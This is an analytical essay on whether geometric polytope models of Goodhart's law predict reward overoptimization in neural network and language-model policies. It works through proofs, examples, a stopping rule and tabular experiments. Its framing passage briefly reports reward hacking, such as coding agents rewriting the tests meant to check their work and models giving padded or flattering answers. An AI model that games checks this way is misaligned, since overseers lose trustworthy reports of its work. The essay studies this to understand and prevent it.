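# Do polytope models of Goodhart's law predict overoptimization in neural network policies?

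## What it would mean for the polytope model to transfer

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It matters in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Designers can rarely write down a reward that captures exactly what they want, so they use a stand-in. Training on the stand-in often improves the behaviour they care about for a while and then makes it worse. This second phase is called overoptimization.

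Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) proposed a geometric explanation of Goodhart's law in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. When a decision problem is small enough to write out as a table of situations and actions, the possible behaviours form a convex polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces and corners. An optimizer that starts inside the solid can at first move straight toward higher reward. Eventually it reaches a face and has to turn, and it may then move away from what the designers wanted.

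Whether this account carries over to neural networks is an open question. The proofs cover finite tables, and the experiments in the same paper solve those tables almost exactly by value iteration, which repeatedly updates the estimated value of every state until the values stop changing. People worry about overoptimization mostly in large networks trained on sampled data, where the table would be too large to write out. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys the failures in such systems, from padded and flattering answers to coding agents that rewrite the tests meant to check their work.

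The link between the two settings is so far mostly an expectation. Karwowski and colleagues expect most training algorithms to roughly follow the path their theory assumes, because that path resembles gradient-based optimization, but they do not prove it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured overoptimization in language models, partly hoping to help others build a theory of Goodhart's law for neural networks, and they suspected a different cause for the fall in true reward.

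### Decision processes, policies and rewards

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the basic vocabulary with the example of a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, the action is to turn the heater on or off, and the physics of the room determines the next state. Together these make a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. If the thermostat rounds temperatures to whole degrees between 40 and 90, the problem fits in a table with 51 rows and two columns.

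A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state, such as turning the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. In Lambert's example, the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The return is the sum of the rewards over time, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor once for every step after the first. With a factor of 0.9, a thermostat that is on target only at the first, second and fourth steps has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.729 = 2.629, while one that is always on target has a return of 10.

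Now suppose the people in the room care about the temperature at the sofa, but the sensor hangs above the radiator. The true reward (R0 in formulas) is for comfort at the sofa, and the proxy reward (R1) is computed from the sensor. A thermostat that starts by switching at random will probably improve on both rewards as it learns to follow the sensor. But once it has maximized the proxy reward, it may leave the sofa at 63°F.

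In a table, the designer can set the entry for each state without changing the others. A neural network computes its action probabilities from parameters that all states share, which is known as function approximation. Function approximation is often the only option. In CartPole, a standard exercise in which a moving cart balances a pole, the state consists of four continuous quantities, so a table cannot list every state.

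### The same pieces in a language model

For a language model, the state is usually the prompt and the action is the entire response, after which the episode ends. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets the problem up this way. As Lambert points out, training a model to use tools over many steps is closer to the thermostat, because the reward arrives only after a sequence of actions.

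Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so the reward is learned. People compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score responses so that the difference in scores predicts which one people prefer. In the usual version, the probability that a person prefers the first response is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first response's score minus the second's. A difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance. The learned score is the proxy reward, and the human judgement behind the comparisons is the true reward. Because human judgements are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a large fixed reward model, the gold reward model, in place of the humans.

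Training starts from a reference policy, typically a model that has already learned to follow instructions. KL divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved from the reference. It is the average, over responses drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of each response's new probability divided by its old one. If the reference policy gives two replies probability 50% each and the new policy gives them 90% and 10%, the KL divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Designers commonly subtract a multiple of this quantity from the reward as a penalty, since a policy that maximizes the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Lambert reports, however, that much of the code for training reasoning models now turns the penalty off.

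Two common ways to increase a language model's proxy reward are best-of-n sampling and policy-gradient training. Best-of-n leaves the parameters unchanged. The model draws n responses, and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If scores never tie, the resulting KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 nats for n = 4 and only about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. In policy-gradient training, the model generates responses, the proxy scores them, and each update changes the parameters to make the higher-scoring responses more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely. For example, if four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the average is 3, and the update weights them by their differences from that average, which are −2, −1, 0 and 3. Because all responses depend on the same parameters, the update also changes the probabilities of responses that were not sampled.

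A made-up example with three possible replies combines these ideas. The proxy slightly overrates padding, and the reference policy gives each reply a third of the time. Steepest ascent here means shifting probability in the permitted direction that raises the proxy fastest.

| | True reward | Proxy reward | Reference policy | Steepest ascent, at its peak in true reward | Best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
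| Concise, correct reply | 5 | 7 | 33% | 47% | 19% |
| Padded, correct reply | 4 | 8 | 33% | 53% | 80% |
| Off-topic reply | 0 | 0 | 33% | 0% | 1% |
| Average true reward | | | 3.00 | 4.47 | 4.14 |

Steepest ascent first moves probability away from the off-topic reply, three-fifths of it to the padded reply and two-fifths to the concise one, and the true reward rises from 3.00 to 4.47. Once the off-topic reply has zero probability, the proxy can increase only if probability moves from the concise reply to the padded one, which lowers the true reward to 4. Under best-of-n, the true reward also rises and then falls to 4, but the policy takes a different path and the peak is lower. The true reward averages 3.89 at n = 2, 4.14 at n = 4 and 4.04 at n = 8.

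### Four claims that "transfer" can mean

The weakest claim, about *shape*, is that a neural policy's true reward rises and then falls as training against the proxy continues. A curve of that form would support the claim if the true reward were measured independently of the proxy and fell while the proxy was still rising. A single run in which the true reward only rises is little evidence against the claim, since the true reward fell in only about a fifth of the tabular experiments by Karwowski and colleagues. Strong evidence against it would require steady improvement in the true reward across many proxies, including bad ones, under long training.

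Even a clear rise and fall would be weak evidence for the polytope model, because quite different theories lead to the same curve. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a result in which selecting harder on the proxy eventually lowers the true goal if extreme errors in the proxy are common enough relative to extreme values of the true goal. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues that an agent of limited capability can benefit from a crude proxy that would lead a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe. Neither argument depends on an optimizer running into a face of a polytope.

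The *mechanism* claim is that the true reward falls because optimization runs into the limits of achievable behaviour. This is literally true of steepest ascent in the three-reply case, where the true reward turns down when one probability reaches zero. Under best-of-n, every reply keeps some probability at every n, but a looser version of the claim still fits, because by n = 4 the off-topic reply is down to one chance in 81 and there is almost nothing left to gain from removing it. Only the looser version can be tested in language models, because their output layer never gives a token a probability of exactly zero.

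The claim that the model transfers would gain support if true reward began to fall just as the behaviours that score badly on both rewards ran out, and the policy changed direction at that point. It would lose support if the change of direction had another source, for instance shared parameters that shift the probabilities of unrelated responses along with the rewarded ones. It would also lose support if the proxy were accurate on ordinary responses and wrong only on unusual ones. Gao and colleagues favour this last explanation, in which optimization moves the policy away from the reward model's training data, to responses where its scores no longer track quality. Wang and colleagues describe the fall in much the same way. In the three-reply case, by contrast, the proxy wrongly scores a reply that the reference policy gives a third of the time. Scoring common responses with both rewards would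 therefore be a useful check, since it would show whether the rewards already disagree on them. It may not settle the matter, because a proxy can be wrong about both common and rare responses.

The *quantity* claim is much more demanding. It requires the angle between the two rewards to predict where the peak lies and how deep the fall is. The relevant angle is the projected angle, measured after removing the parts of each reward that cannot affect the ranking of policies. For the three replies, this only means subtracting each reward's average, which gives an angle of about 17.5 degrees. The theory suggests that a small angle should produce a later peak and a shallower fall. To test this on neural policies, an experimenter would estimate the angle for a range of proxies before training, then check whether the estimates correctly rank the resulting curves by how late they peak and how far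 they fall. The claim would fail if proxies at similar angles gave very different curves, or if a simpler quantity, such as the size of the reward model, predicted the curves just as well.

Even in tables, the angle alone cannot predict overoptimization exactly. In the example, steepest ascent and best-of-n reach different peaks at the same angle, and a true reward tilted 17.5 degrees to the other side of the proxy, towards padding, would never fall at all. Larger problems add a measurement error that is easy to miss in small tables. The projected angle does not weight responses by how often a policy gives them, whereas an estimate from samples includes only responses the policy produces. A proxy that errs badly on rare responses can therefore look well aligned in a sample from the reference policy.

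The final claim, the *remedy* claim, is that the stopping rule Karwowski and colleagues derive from the geometry also works for neural policies. The rule halts training once the proxy return gained per unit of movement through the polytope drops below a threshold, which depends on the largest angle the designer thinks possible. In the three-reply case, the correct angle gives a threshold of about 1.85. The gain is 6.16 per unit before the turn and 0.71 after it, so the rule stops steepest ascent exactly at the peak.

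The test would succeed only if the rule stopped at or before the peak, in runs where nobody used the true reward to pick the stopping point, and kept a worthwhile part of the improvement. Without the second condition, a rule that never started training would pass, since it also avoids every fall. The claim would also fail in practice if nobody could estimate the rule's inputs well enough. These are the bound on the angle and the distance moved between occupancy measures, the vectors that record how often a policy takes each action in each state. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a classifier to estimate ratios between such measures for a different method. This suggests that approximations are possible, though that method's guarantees then depend on the size of the estimation error.

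The remedy does not depend on the mechanism. Its safety guarantee is based on comparing any two policies, regardless of the route the optimizer took between them, and Karwowski and colleagues note that an irregular route can only make the rule stop at a worse point than necessary. Training that looks nothing like steepest ascent could still stop safely if both inputs were right. But if the designer underestimates the angle, the guarantee fails even for an optimizer that follows steepest ascent exactly.

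## What the polytope model proves

Karwowski and colleagues get their results by representing a policy as its occupancy measure (how often it takes each action in each state) rather than its action probabilities. The return is then a weighted sum of these frequencies, and the possible occupancy measures form a polytope.

### Occupancy measures and returns

The occupancy measure η of a policy has one entry for each state s and action a:

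η(s, a) = Σ γ^t × P(the policy is in s and takes a at step t), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here γ is the discount factor, so each entry is a sum of discounted visits, just as a return is a sum of discounted rewards. For the thermostat, η has 102 entries, two for each of the 51 temperatures. The entries sum to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

The expected return is the sum, over all steps, of γ^t times the expected reward at step t. That expected reward is itself a sum over states and actions, in which each pair contributes its probability times its reward. The order of addition doesn't matter, so one can first collect all the terms that belong to a single pair, and they come to η(s, a) × R(s, a). The expected return J of a policy π is therefore a dot product:

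J(π) = η · R

*The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) gives the same derivation but multiplies every occupancy by 1 − γ so that they sum to one. This shrinks the polytope without changing its shape or angles.

The return is not a weighted sum of the action probabilities, because turning the heater on more often at 60°F changes which temperatures occur later, and so how much the thermostat's other settings matter. The occupancy measure already includes these effects.

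Nothing important is lost in the change of description. Dividing each entry by the total for its state gives back the action probabilities, except in states the policy never visits, where they make no difference. (The formula that Karwowski and colleagues print has an extra factor of 1 − γ, which would make the thermostat's probabilities add up to 0.1. Milosevic and Scherf have it right.)

### Why the achievable set is a polytope

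Not every list of 102 nonnegative numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy. The numbers also have to balance, for every state s′:

Σ η(s′, a) over actions a = μ(s′) + γ × Σ τ(s′ | s, a) η(s, a) over all s and a

where μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′ and τ(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving there from s after action a. The left side is the total discounted time in s′. It has to equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted flow from all states. Karwowski and colleagues rely on a textbook result that these conditions are also sufficient, meaning that every nonnegative solution is the occupancy measure of some policy.

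Because the equations are linear, a point halfway between two solutions is also a solution, so the set is convex. Tossing a coin at the start to choose between two policies, then following the chosen one throughout, gives the halfway point. Some single policy has the same occupancy measure, though its action probabilities are generally not the average of those of the two original policies.

Each state gives one equation, so |S| equations constrain |S||A| unknowns, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. That leaves |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, or 51 for the thermostat. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the set has at most this many dimensions. They also show that the policies giving every action some probability fill an open region of the space, so the set has exactly this many. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification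 in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that the correspondence is continuous in both directions for these policies, so a small change in one description makes only a small change in the other.

In the description used in *Geometry and convergence of natural policy gradient methods* (Müller and Montúfar, 2022), the polytope's faces come only from the requirement that no entry be negative. A policy therefore reaches a face when the probability of some action in some state drops to zero. At a corner, the policy takes only one action in each state it visits, so the corners are the deterministic policies.

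To prove that these corners span the whole set, Karwowski and colleagues take any policy's occupancy measure and choose a deterministic policy that uses only actions the original policy also uses. They subtract the largest multiple of the deterministic policy's occupancy measure that leaves no entry negative, which reduces at least one entry to zero. After rescaling, the remainder still satisfies the balance equations and uses fewer actions. They repeat this step until they have written the original occupancy measure as a weighted average of corners.

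*The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) also shows that the polytope's faces, edges and corners fit together exactly as they do in the set of action-probability tables. If every temperature can occur, the thermostat's polytope is a skewed 51-dimensional cube with 102 faces and about 2.3 quadrillion corners.

Finding the best policy now means maximizing the weighted sum η · R over the polytope, a solid with flat faces, so it is a linear program. Policies with the same return lie on one flat slice through the polytope, and the slices for different returns are parallel. At least one corner attains the maximum. An optimizer that can move freely through the polytope can't get stuck at a local maximum below the global one. The true return is also a weighted sum over the same polytope, with different weights.

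### The projected angle

The projected angle leaves out the parts of a reward that cannot affect the ranking of policies, which can be hard to spot in a problem with many steps. For example, suppose a designer adds to the thermostat's reward a bonus that depends on the current temperature, and at the same step subtracts γ times the expected bonus at the next temperature. Over a whole episode, these terms cancel in expectation except for the bonus at the start, which no policy can influence.

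Karwowski and colleagues remove all such parts by projecting the reward vector onto the directions in which an occupancy measure can move within the polytope. They write this projection as M and define the projected angle as the angle between the projected true reward, MR0, and the projected proxy reward, MR1. They prove that this angle is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order (Proposition 2).

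A small example is enough to illustrate the rest of the theory. A model receives one prompt and chooses one of three replies, and the episode ends. The occupancy of each reply is its probability, so the polytope is a triangle. The flattering reply has a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.2, the honest reply has a proxy reward of 0.8 and a true reward of 1, and the blank reply has 0 for both.

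The probabilities sum to one, so the projection subtracts each reward's average from its entries, as in the earlier three-reply case. The proxy (1, 0.8, 0) becomes (0.4, 0.2, −0.6) and the true reward (0.2, 1, 0) becomes (−0.2, 0.6, −0.4). Both projected vectors have length of about 0.75, and their cosine is 0.28/0.56 = 0.5, so the projected angle is 60 degrees.

Karwowski and colleagues define M as the projection onto the "span" of the polytope, but the definition only works if M keeps the directions parallel to the polytope and drops the rest. The literal span of this triangle is the whole three-dimensional space, so projecting onto it would change nothing and the angle would be 40 degrees. The rewards (1, 0.8, 0) and (2, 1.8, 1) would then be 21 degrees apart despite ranking every policy identically, which would contradict Proposition 2.

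### How the true reward comes to fall

Suppose the model starts by choosing each reply a third of the time. It is inside the triangle, so every direction is open, and the fastest way to raise the proxy is to move parallel to the projected proxy. For each unit of distance, the true return changes by the length of MR0 times the cosine of the projected angle. This is positive whenever the angle is below 90 degrees, so the true return has to rise at first. (The guarantee needs a start in the interior. A model that began with half flattering and half honest replies would lose true return immediately.)

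The probability of a blank reply falls until it reaches zero, at the point (5/9, 4/9, 0). Steepest ascent can't continue in the same direction, because the probability would become negative, so it follows the projection of the proxy onto the face it has hit. Here that face is the edge of the triangle between the flattering and the honest reply. The proxy is slightly higher for the flattering reply, so the path runs along the edge to the flattering corner, and the true return falls.

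| Point on the path | Flattering, honest, blank | Proxy return | True return | True return if the true reward were (1, 0, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Contact with the edge | 5/9, 4/9, 0 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| End | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The true reward in the last column is also 60 degrees from the proxy, but on the other side. The true return is the same up to the edge and then keeps rising. An observer who saw both returns up to that point could not tell the two cases apart.

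When steepest ascent reaches a face, the true reward can start to fall only if the angle between the true and proxy rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular to the face. In the triangle, the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular is about 11 degrees, so any true reward at a smaller angle to the proxy would rise all the way to the flattering corner. Karwowski and colleagues conclude that overoptimization is less likely when the projected angle is small. In larger problems, steepest ascent may reach one face after another, and the same condition applies at each.

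Their own illustration has two states and two actions, which makes the polytope a quadrilateral. They train on two proxies with a method that approximates steepest ascent. Under one, the true return rises until the path bends at an edge, then falls. Their text describes this proxy as the closer of the two to the true reward. That must be a slip, because in their reward tables the other proxy is the average of this one and the true reward, to within rounding, so it can't be the more distant. With the labels corrected, the illustration agrees with the theory.

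A small angle makes a fall in true return less likely, but the fall can still be large. For example, a policy might choose among 1,001 replies, of which 500 are good (1 on both rewards), 500 are bad (0 on both) and one exploits the proxy, with a true reward of 0 and a proxy reward of 1.1. The rewards differ on only that reply, and the projected angle is only 4 degrees. From the uniform policy, steepest ascent first raises the true return from 0.50 to 0.998 by removing the bad replies. It then moves all the probability to the exploit, and the true return drops to zero. For this proxy, the angle would have to be about 0.4 degrees to rule out any fall, compared with 11 in the triangle. I think this is the most important qualification to the geometric account, because a learned reward with a few severe errors resembles this case more than the triangle.

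### Why the proxy gains only slow down

By Proposition 3, the proxy return gained per unit of distance never increases along the path of steepest ascent. In the triangle, it falls from 0.75 before the turn to 0.14 after it.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the second segment of a path gained proxy return faster than the first. Because the polytope is convex, the straight line from the start of the first segment to the end of the second also lies inside it. This line reaches the same proxy return and is no longer than the two segments together, so its rate of gain is at least their average rate, and therefore higher than the first segment's. This contradicts the assumption that the optimizer took the steepest available direction on the first segment.

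This means the path can only turn further from the proxy, so it cannot follow a face and later leave it in the direction of the proxy. The share of possible true rewards that the next segment would lower can also only grow. In this sense, more optimization makes a fall in true reward more likely, although a particular true reward can still fall on one segment and recover on the next.

### The stopping rule

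A designer who sees only the proxy can't know which way the true reward leans, but may be able to bound the angle between them. Theorem 1 tells the designer when such a bound, θ, is enough to trust a move from policy A to policy B. Some true reward within θ of the proxy ranks A above B if and only if

(J1(B) − J1(A)) / ‖η_B − η_A‖ < sin θ × ‖MR1‖

where J1 is the proxy return and ‖ ‖ denotes the length of a vector. The left side is the proxy return gained per unit of distance.

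Let α be the angle between the move and the projected proxy. The left side then equals ‖MR1‖ cos α. In the worst case, the true reward is tilted a further θ away from the move, so the angle between them is α + θ. The move lowers that true reward if α + θ is more than 90 degrees, or equivalently if cos α < sin θ. Karwowski and colleagues state the theorem for θ up to 180 degrees, but it holds only up to 90, because beyond that sin θ shrinks while the set of possible true rewards keeps growing.

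Corollary 1 derives the stopping rule from the theorem. The optimizer halts before the first step that falls below this threshold. For the triangle with θ = 60 degrees, the threshold is 0.87 × 0.75 = 0.65. The first segment gains 0.75 in proxy return per unit, so the optimizer takes it. The second gains only 0.14, so the optimizer stops at the edge, where the true return peaks at 0.56. Equivalently, the cosine of the angle between the path and the proxy drops from 1 to 0.19, which is below sin 60° = 0.87. In the problem with 1,001 replies, the rule with the correct bound of 4 degrees also stops in the right place and keeps the true return of 0.998.

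But the rule stops in the same place even when continuing would not lower the true reward. If the true reward were (1, 0, 0.2), stopping at the edge would give up a rise from 0.56 to 1.00. Karwowski and colleagues argue that, just past the stopping point, almost surely only one of the possible true rewards would fall. That can't be right when the path turns sharply. In the triangle, about two-fifths of the reward directions within 60 degrees of the proxy would fall along the edge, and the rest would rise.

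The published pseudocode for the rule has two errors, so anyone implementing it should work from the inequality instead. In the October 2023 preprint by Karwowski and colleagues, the loop continues while the gain is at or below the threshold, which is backwards, and the ICLR 2024 version keeps the error. The pseudocode also computes the threshold from the length of the unprojected reward. For the triangle this gives 1.11, more than any direction can gain, so the code as printed would run past the edge to the flattering corner. Reversing the inequality alone would make it stop at the uniform policy, so both corrections are necessary. The errors probably don't affect the experiments, since Karwowski and colleagues report using the criterion from Corollary 1.

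### Guarantees about the worst case

Corollary 1 also includes the stronger claim that, among all policies on the optimizer's path, the one where the rule stops has the highest worst-case true return over every true reward of a fixed size within θ of the proxy. The appendix has no proof of this claim, which is false in general.

Proposition 4 makes it possible to check, because it gives a formula for the worst case. Let p be how far a policy lies in the direction of the projected proxy and q how far it lies to the side. (Both distances start from the point where every projected reward is worth zero, which with a single prompt is the uniform policy.) The worst-case true return is

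‖MR1‖ × (p cos θ − q sin θ)

so the policy with the best guarantee is the one that maximizes p − q tan θ. Progress along the proxy counts in full, and every sideways step carries a penalty that grows with the designer's uncertainty. The penalty is 1.73 per unit at 60 degrees and 0.42 at 23. The worst case is a minimum of linear functions and therefore concave (the proof has "convex", another slip), so any local maximum is also the global one.

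For the triangle at 60 degrees, the formula and the stopping rule agree. The guarantee is strongest at the point of contact with the edge, where the true return is at least 0.16 above its starting value.

They disagree for four replies with proxy rewards of 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0 and a bound of 23 degrees. Steepest ascent from the uniform policy eliminates the worst reply, then the next worst, and reaches the policy (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0). The rule stops there because the last segment would raise proxy reward by 0.283 per unit of distance, just under the threshold of 0.289. The guaranteed gain in true return is 0.32 at this point and 0.34 at the end of the path, where the model always gives the top-scoring reply. Under some possible true rewards, return falls slightly on the last segment but still ends at least 0.34 above its starting value. Under the true reward with the smallest gain at the stopping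 point, return is still rising.

The stopping rule still guarantees that no true reward within the bound falls at any step before the stopping point, and that the next step would lower at least one of them. The rule suits a designer who wants to avoid losing true return at any step, while Proposition 4 suits one who cares only about the final policy's worst case. Proposition 4 also doesn't depend on the path, since it compares all policies in the polytope.

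Proposition 5 is meant to limit how much true return a designer forgoes by stopping. When both rewards have length 1 and the angle between them is θ, the shortfall from the best possible true return is supposed to be at most

diameter of the polytope − ‖η_n − η_0‖ cos θ

where η_0 is the starting point and η_n the stopping point. The diameter is the most that any policy could gain, and the second term is what the optimizer has gained already. Karwowski and colleagues suggest 2/(1 − γ) as a crude upper limit on the diameter, which for the thermostat is 20.

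The second term is correct only while the path runs parallel to the projected proxy. After a turn, true return no longer changes with distance travelled at the rate cos θ, and the bound can fail. With the triangle's rewards centred and scaled to length 1, the shortfall at the flattering corner is 1.07, but the bound is only 1.01. Where the path meets the edge, the bound holds but is loose, with a shortfall of 0.59 and a bound of 1.21.

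## Tabular experiments on how often true reward falls

The geometry shows when true return can fall, but not how often it does. Karwowski and colleagues estimated the frequency by generating thousands of small decision problems, giving each a true reward and a series of proxies, and recording the true return as they optimized each proxy harder.

### Problems, rewards and optimizers

The problems came from four families. In a gridworld, an agent moves around a square grid of up to 14 × 14 cells, and the episode ends when it reaches either of two opposite corners. A cliff world has a row of cliff cells along the bottom, and an agent moving beside them has a 50% chance of falling in. Random problems have 2 to 512 states and 2 to 4 actions, with transition probabilities chosen uniformly at random. In tree problems, each action leads down a different branch. Half of the leaves end the episode,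 and the rest send the agent back to the root.

Rewards depend only on the state the agent enters. In most problems, terminal states give a random reward between 0 and 1 and other states give a random reward between −1 and 0, so finishing quickly usually earns a higher total. Cliff cells give rewards as low as −5, and some gridworlds contain a random path to the goal along which the reward is zero. For each problem, Karwowski and colleagues drew two rewards in this way and set a random share of their entries to zero. One was the true reward, and the proxies were ten blends of the two, running from the true reward towards the unrelated one.

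Karwowski and colleagues considered steepest ascent infeasible to compute on problems of this size, so they used two other methods, which they observed to follow roughly the same path. Maximal causal entropy finds the policy that maximizes the reward plus a bonus for acting randomly, weighted by a number α. Boltzmann rationality gives each action a probability proportional to exp(value/α), where value is the expected return from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. Both methods give a nearly uniform policy when α is large and approach the policy that maximizes the proxy as α approaches zero. They define optimization pressure as e^(−α), which runs from 0 to 1, and measured the true return at 27 pressures between 0.01 and 0.99.

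They measure overoptimization by the normalised drop height. To compute it, they rescale the true reward so that the worst policy has a return of 0 and the best a return of 1, then subtract the final true return from the highest one reached. The triangle of flattering, honest and blank replies needs no rescaling, and the two methods give the same policies there because it involves only one decision. The true return rises from 0.40 to 0.48 and then drops to 0.20, so the drop height is 0.28.

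The published definitions of the drop in true reward differ in sign. The October 2023 preprint by Karwowski and colleagues reverses the subtraction, so the drop could never be positive, yet it counts cases where the drop is above zero. The ICLR version corrects the main definition but not the one in the appendix. The error doesn't seem to affect the results, which treat larger drops as larger positive numbers throughout.

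### A fall in one case out of five

The experiment produced 30,400 data points, and the true return fell in 19.3% of them. Karwowski and colleagues conclude that overoptimization is common but not universal. Random rewards in ordinary small problems can cause a fall without anyone designing a bad proxy.

The percentage is less informative because it depends on how the rewards were sampled. In the triangle, half of the possible true rewards beyond the 11-degree limit fall during steepest ascent. The percentage would therefore be zero if an experimenter sampled only true rewards within 10 degrees of the proxy, and about 44% if the angles were spread evenly from 0 to 90 degrees.

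Karwowski and colleagues argue that their blends cover a wide range of angles because two random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, but this is only true if the entries average about zero. Most of the entries in these rewards are random numbers between −1 and 0, and two long lists of such numbers are about 41 degrees apart. Setting entries to zero pushes the two rewards further apart, and the projection changes the angle again, so the spread of angles is hard to work out from the description. Both rewards in a pair also make terminal states good and other states bad. Pairs without this shared pattern might well produce more falls.

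A deeper problem with random rewards is that real proxies are not random. A commenter on Karwowski and colleagues' forum post about the work called choosing rewards uniformly at random "an extremely dubious assumption". Blending two random rewards spreads the proxy's error thinly over the whole table, whereas a learned reward may have a few severe errors, as in the problem with 1,001 replies.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses proxies of this other kind. In one experiment, each of three random tabular problems has a proxy equal to the true reward plus a bonus on only three transitions. The experimenters chose the transitions and the size of the bonus so that maximizing the proxy would lead to a poor policy, and the three resulting policies ranked at the 19th, 12th and 17th percentiles of true return. An experimenter can make harmful proxies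 almost any share of the total in tabular problems by choosing which proxies to test.

The uniform distributions also keep every reward entry within fixed limits. The 19.3% figure is therefore little evidence for or against theories that attribute falls in true reward to extreme errors in the proxy, such as those that *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) cites.

Any drop in true reward above zero counts as a fall, and small drops greatly outnumber large ones, since drop sizes follow a roughly exponential distribution. The settings Karwowski and colleagues describe imply 1,600 cliff-world points and 3,200 tree points for each method, but their results table has 2,600 and 1,920. Because the overall figure is an average over the families, a different mix of problems would change it.

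### How well the angle predicts the fall

Karwowski and colleagues tested whether a larger projected angle brings an earlier peak and a deeper fall. They used a separate set of random problems, most with 8 to 64 states and 2 to 16 actions. Both relationships have the expected direction, with a correlation of 0.29 between the angle and the drop height, and −0.34 between the angle and the pressure at which true return peaks.

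The angle between the rewards is only weakly related to the drop height and the peak's location. A straight line in the angle accounts for 8% of the variation in the first (R² = 0.08) and 12% in the second. If the angle is in radians, the fitted line predicts an average drop of only 0.03 for perpendicular rewards. For angles below about 19 degrees, it predicts a negative drop, which is impossible.

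This is consistent with the geometry, because true rewards at the same angle can point in different directions, as in the triangle. A straight line also summarizes the data poorly when many drops are exactly zero.

The correlations may also understate the angle's usefulness because they pool many different problems. Within one problem, the angle might rank the ten proxies quite accurately even if the size of the drops varies a lot between problems. Karwowski and colleagues note that in many of their examples the closer proxies peak later. But they report only the pooled correlations, and a ranking within each problem would be a more relevant test of the quantity claim.

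So far, the quantity claim has weak support even in small tabular environments, where an experimenter can compute the angle exactly and solve for the policies almost exactly. A correlation of 0.3 between angle and drop height in neural policies would match the tabular result, so it would count in favour of transfer. But it would do little to help a designer predict when true reward will peak in a particular training run.

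### Numbers of states and actions

Karwowski and colleagues found that the number of states made no significant difference to the drop height. The correlation between the two was −0.01 among problems with 8 to 64 states, and again −0.01 among larger problems, whose range of sizes they don't give. They take this to suggest that overoptimization will remain a concern in larger and more realistic problems.

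The first test could easily have missed a moderate effect. Its average drop was about 0.027, and the 95% confidence interval for the change in that drop between 8 and 64 states runs from a decrease of 0.010 to an increase of 0.004. The second test gives a tighter bound per state added, allowing a decrease of up to 0.008 or an increase of up to 0.002 for every 1,000 states.

Both tests also used only random problems, where extra states add little complexity. With many states and random transitions, almost any action can lead almost anywhere, so a decision has little influence on what happens later, except by changing the chance that the episode ends. Doubling the number of states mostly adds more small decisions of the same kind. A larger maze or a longer coding task can instead involve longer chains of decisions that depend on one another.

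The null result gives some reason not to expect overoptimization to vanish just because a problem is large. It doesn't show how function approximation affects overoptimization, because a tabular policy doesn't use function approximation, even if the table has a million rows.

Karwowski and colleagues describe the effect of the number of actions as surprisingly significant, but the fitted line falls by only 0.00011 for each added action. Going from 2 to 16 actions would lower the expected drop from about 0.0085 to 0.0070. The correlation is −0.06 and R² rounds to 0.0, so the number of actions explains almost none of the variation in the drop.

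Even the statistical significance is doubtful. The reported p-value, below 10^(−8), implies a sample of roughly 10,000 points, which would be ten proxies for each of 1,000 problems. The ten points for each problem share the same pair of rewards, so they are not independent. If each group of ten carried only as much information as one point, the p-value would be about 0.06.

The two datasets differ by more than either effect, and the difference is unexplained. The tests of states and actions supposedly start from the same settings, but the average drop from the fitted lines is about 0.027 in the first and 0.008 in the second. Some other setting probably changed between them. Until someone identifies it, small effects in these data deserve little weight.

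Two other correlations, also small, are more in line with expectations. Agents with a lower discount factor had slightly smaller drops (the correlation between discount factor and drop height was 0.07). The correlation between the predictability of transitions and drop height was 0.03, and Karwowski and colleagues describe predictability as playing no role.

### What stopping early costs

When Karwowski and colleagues applied their stopping rule to the problems from the prevalence experiment, it prevented every fall in true reward. Theorem 1 already guarantees this when the bound on the angle is correct, so the result is mainly a check that the implementation works. The amount of true reward lost by stopping early is more informative, because the theory bounds it only loosely.

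The table shows the percentage of true reward lost by stopping early under maximal causal entropy. The mean losses under Boltzmann rationality are within about two percentage points of the values in the table.

| Problems | Mean loss | Median loss | A quarter of runs lost at least | Largest gain from stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff worlds | 44% | 44% | 72% | 14% |
| Gridworlds with a free path | 41% | 36% | 70% | 62% |
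| Other gridworlds | 29% | 21% | 46% | 21% |
| Tree problems | 20% | 10% | 36% | 49% |
| Random problems | 10% | 0.1% | 15% | 43% |

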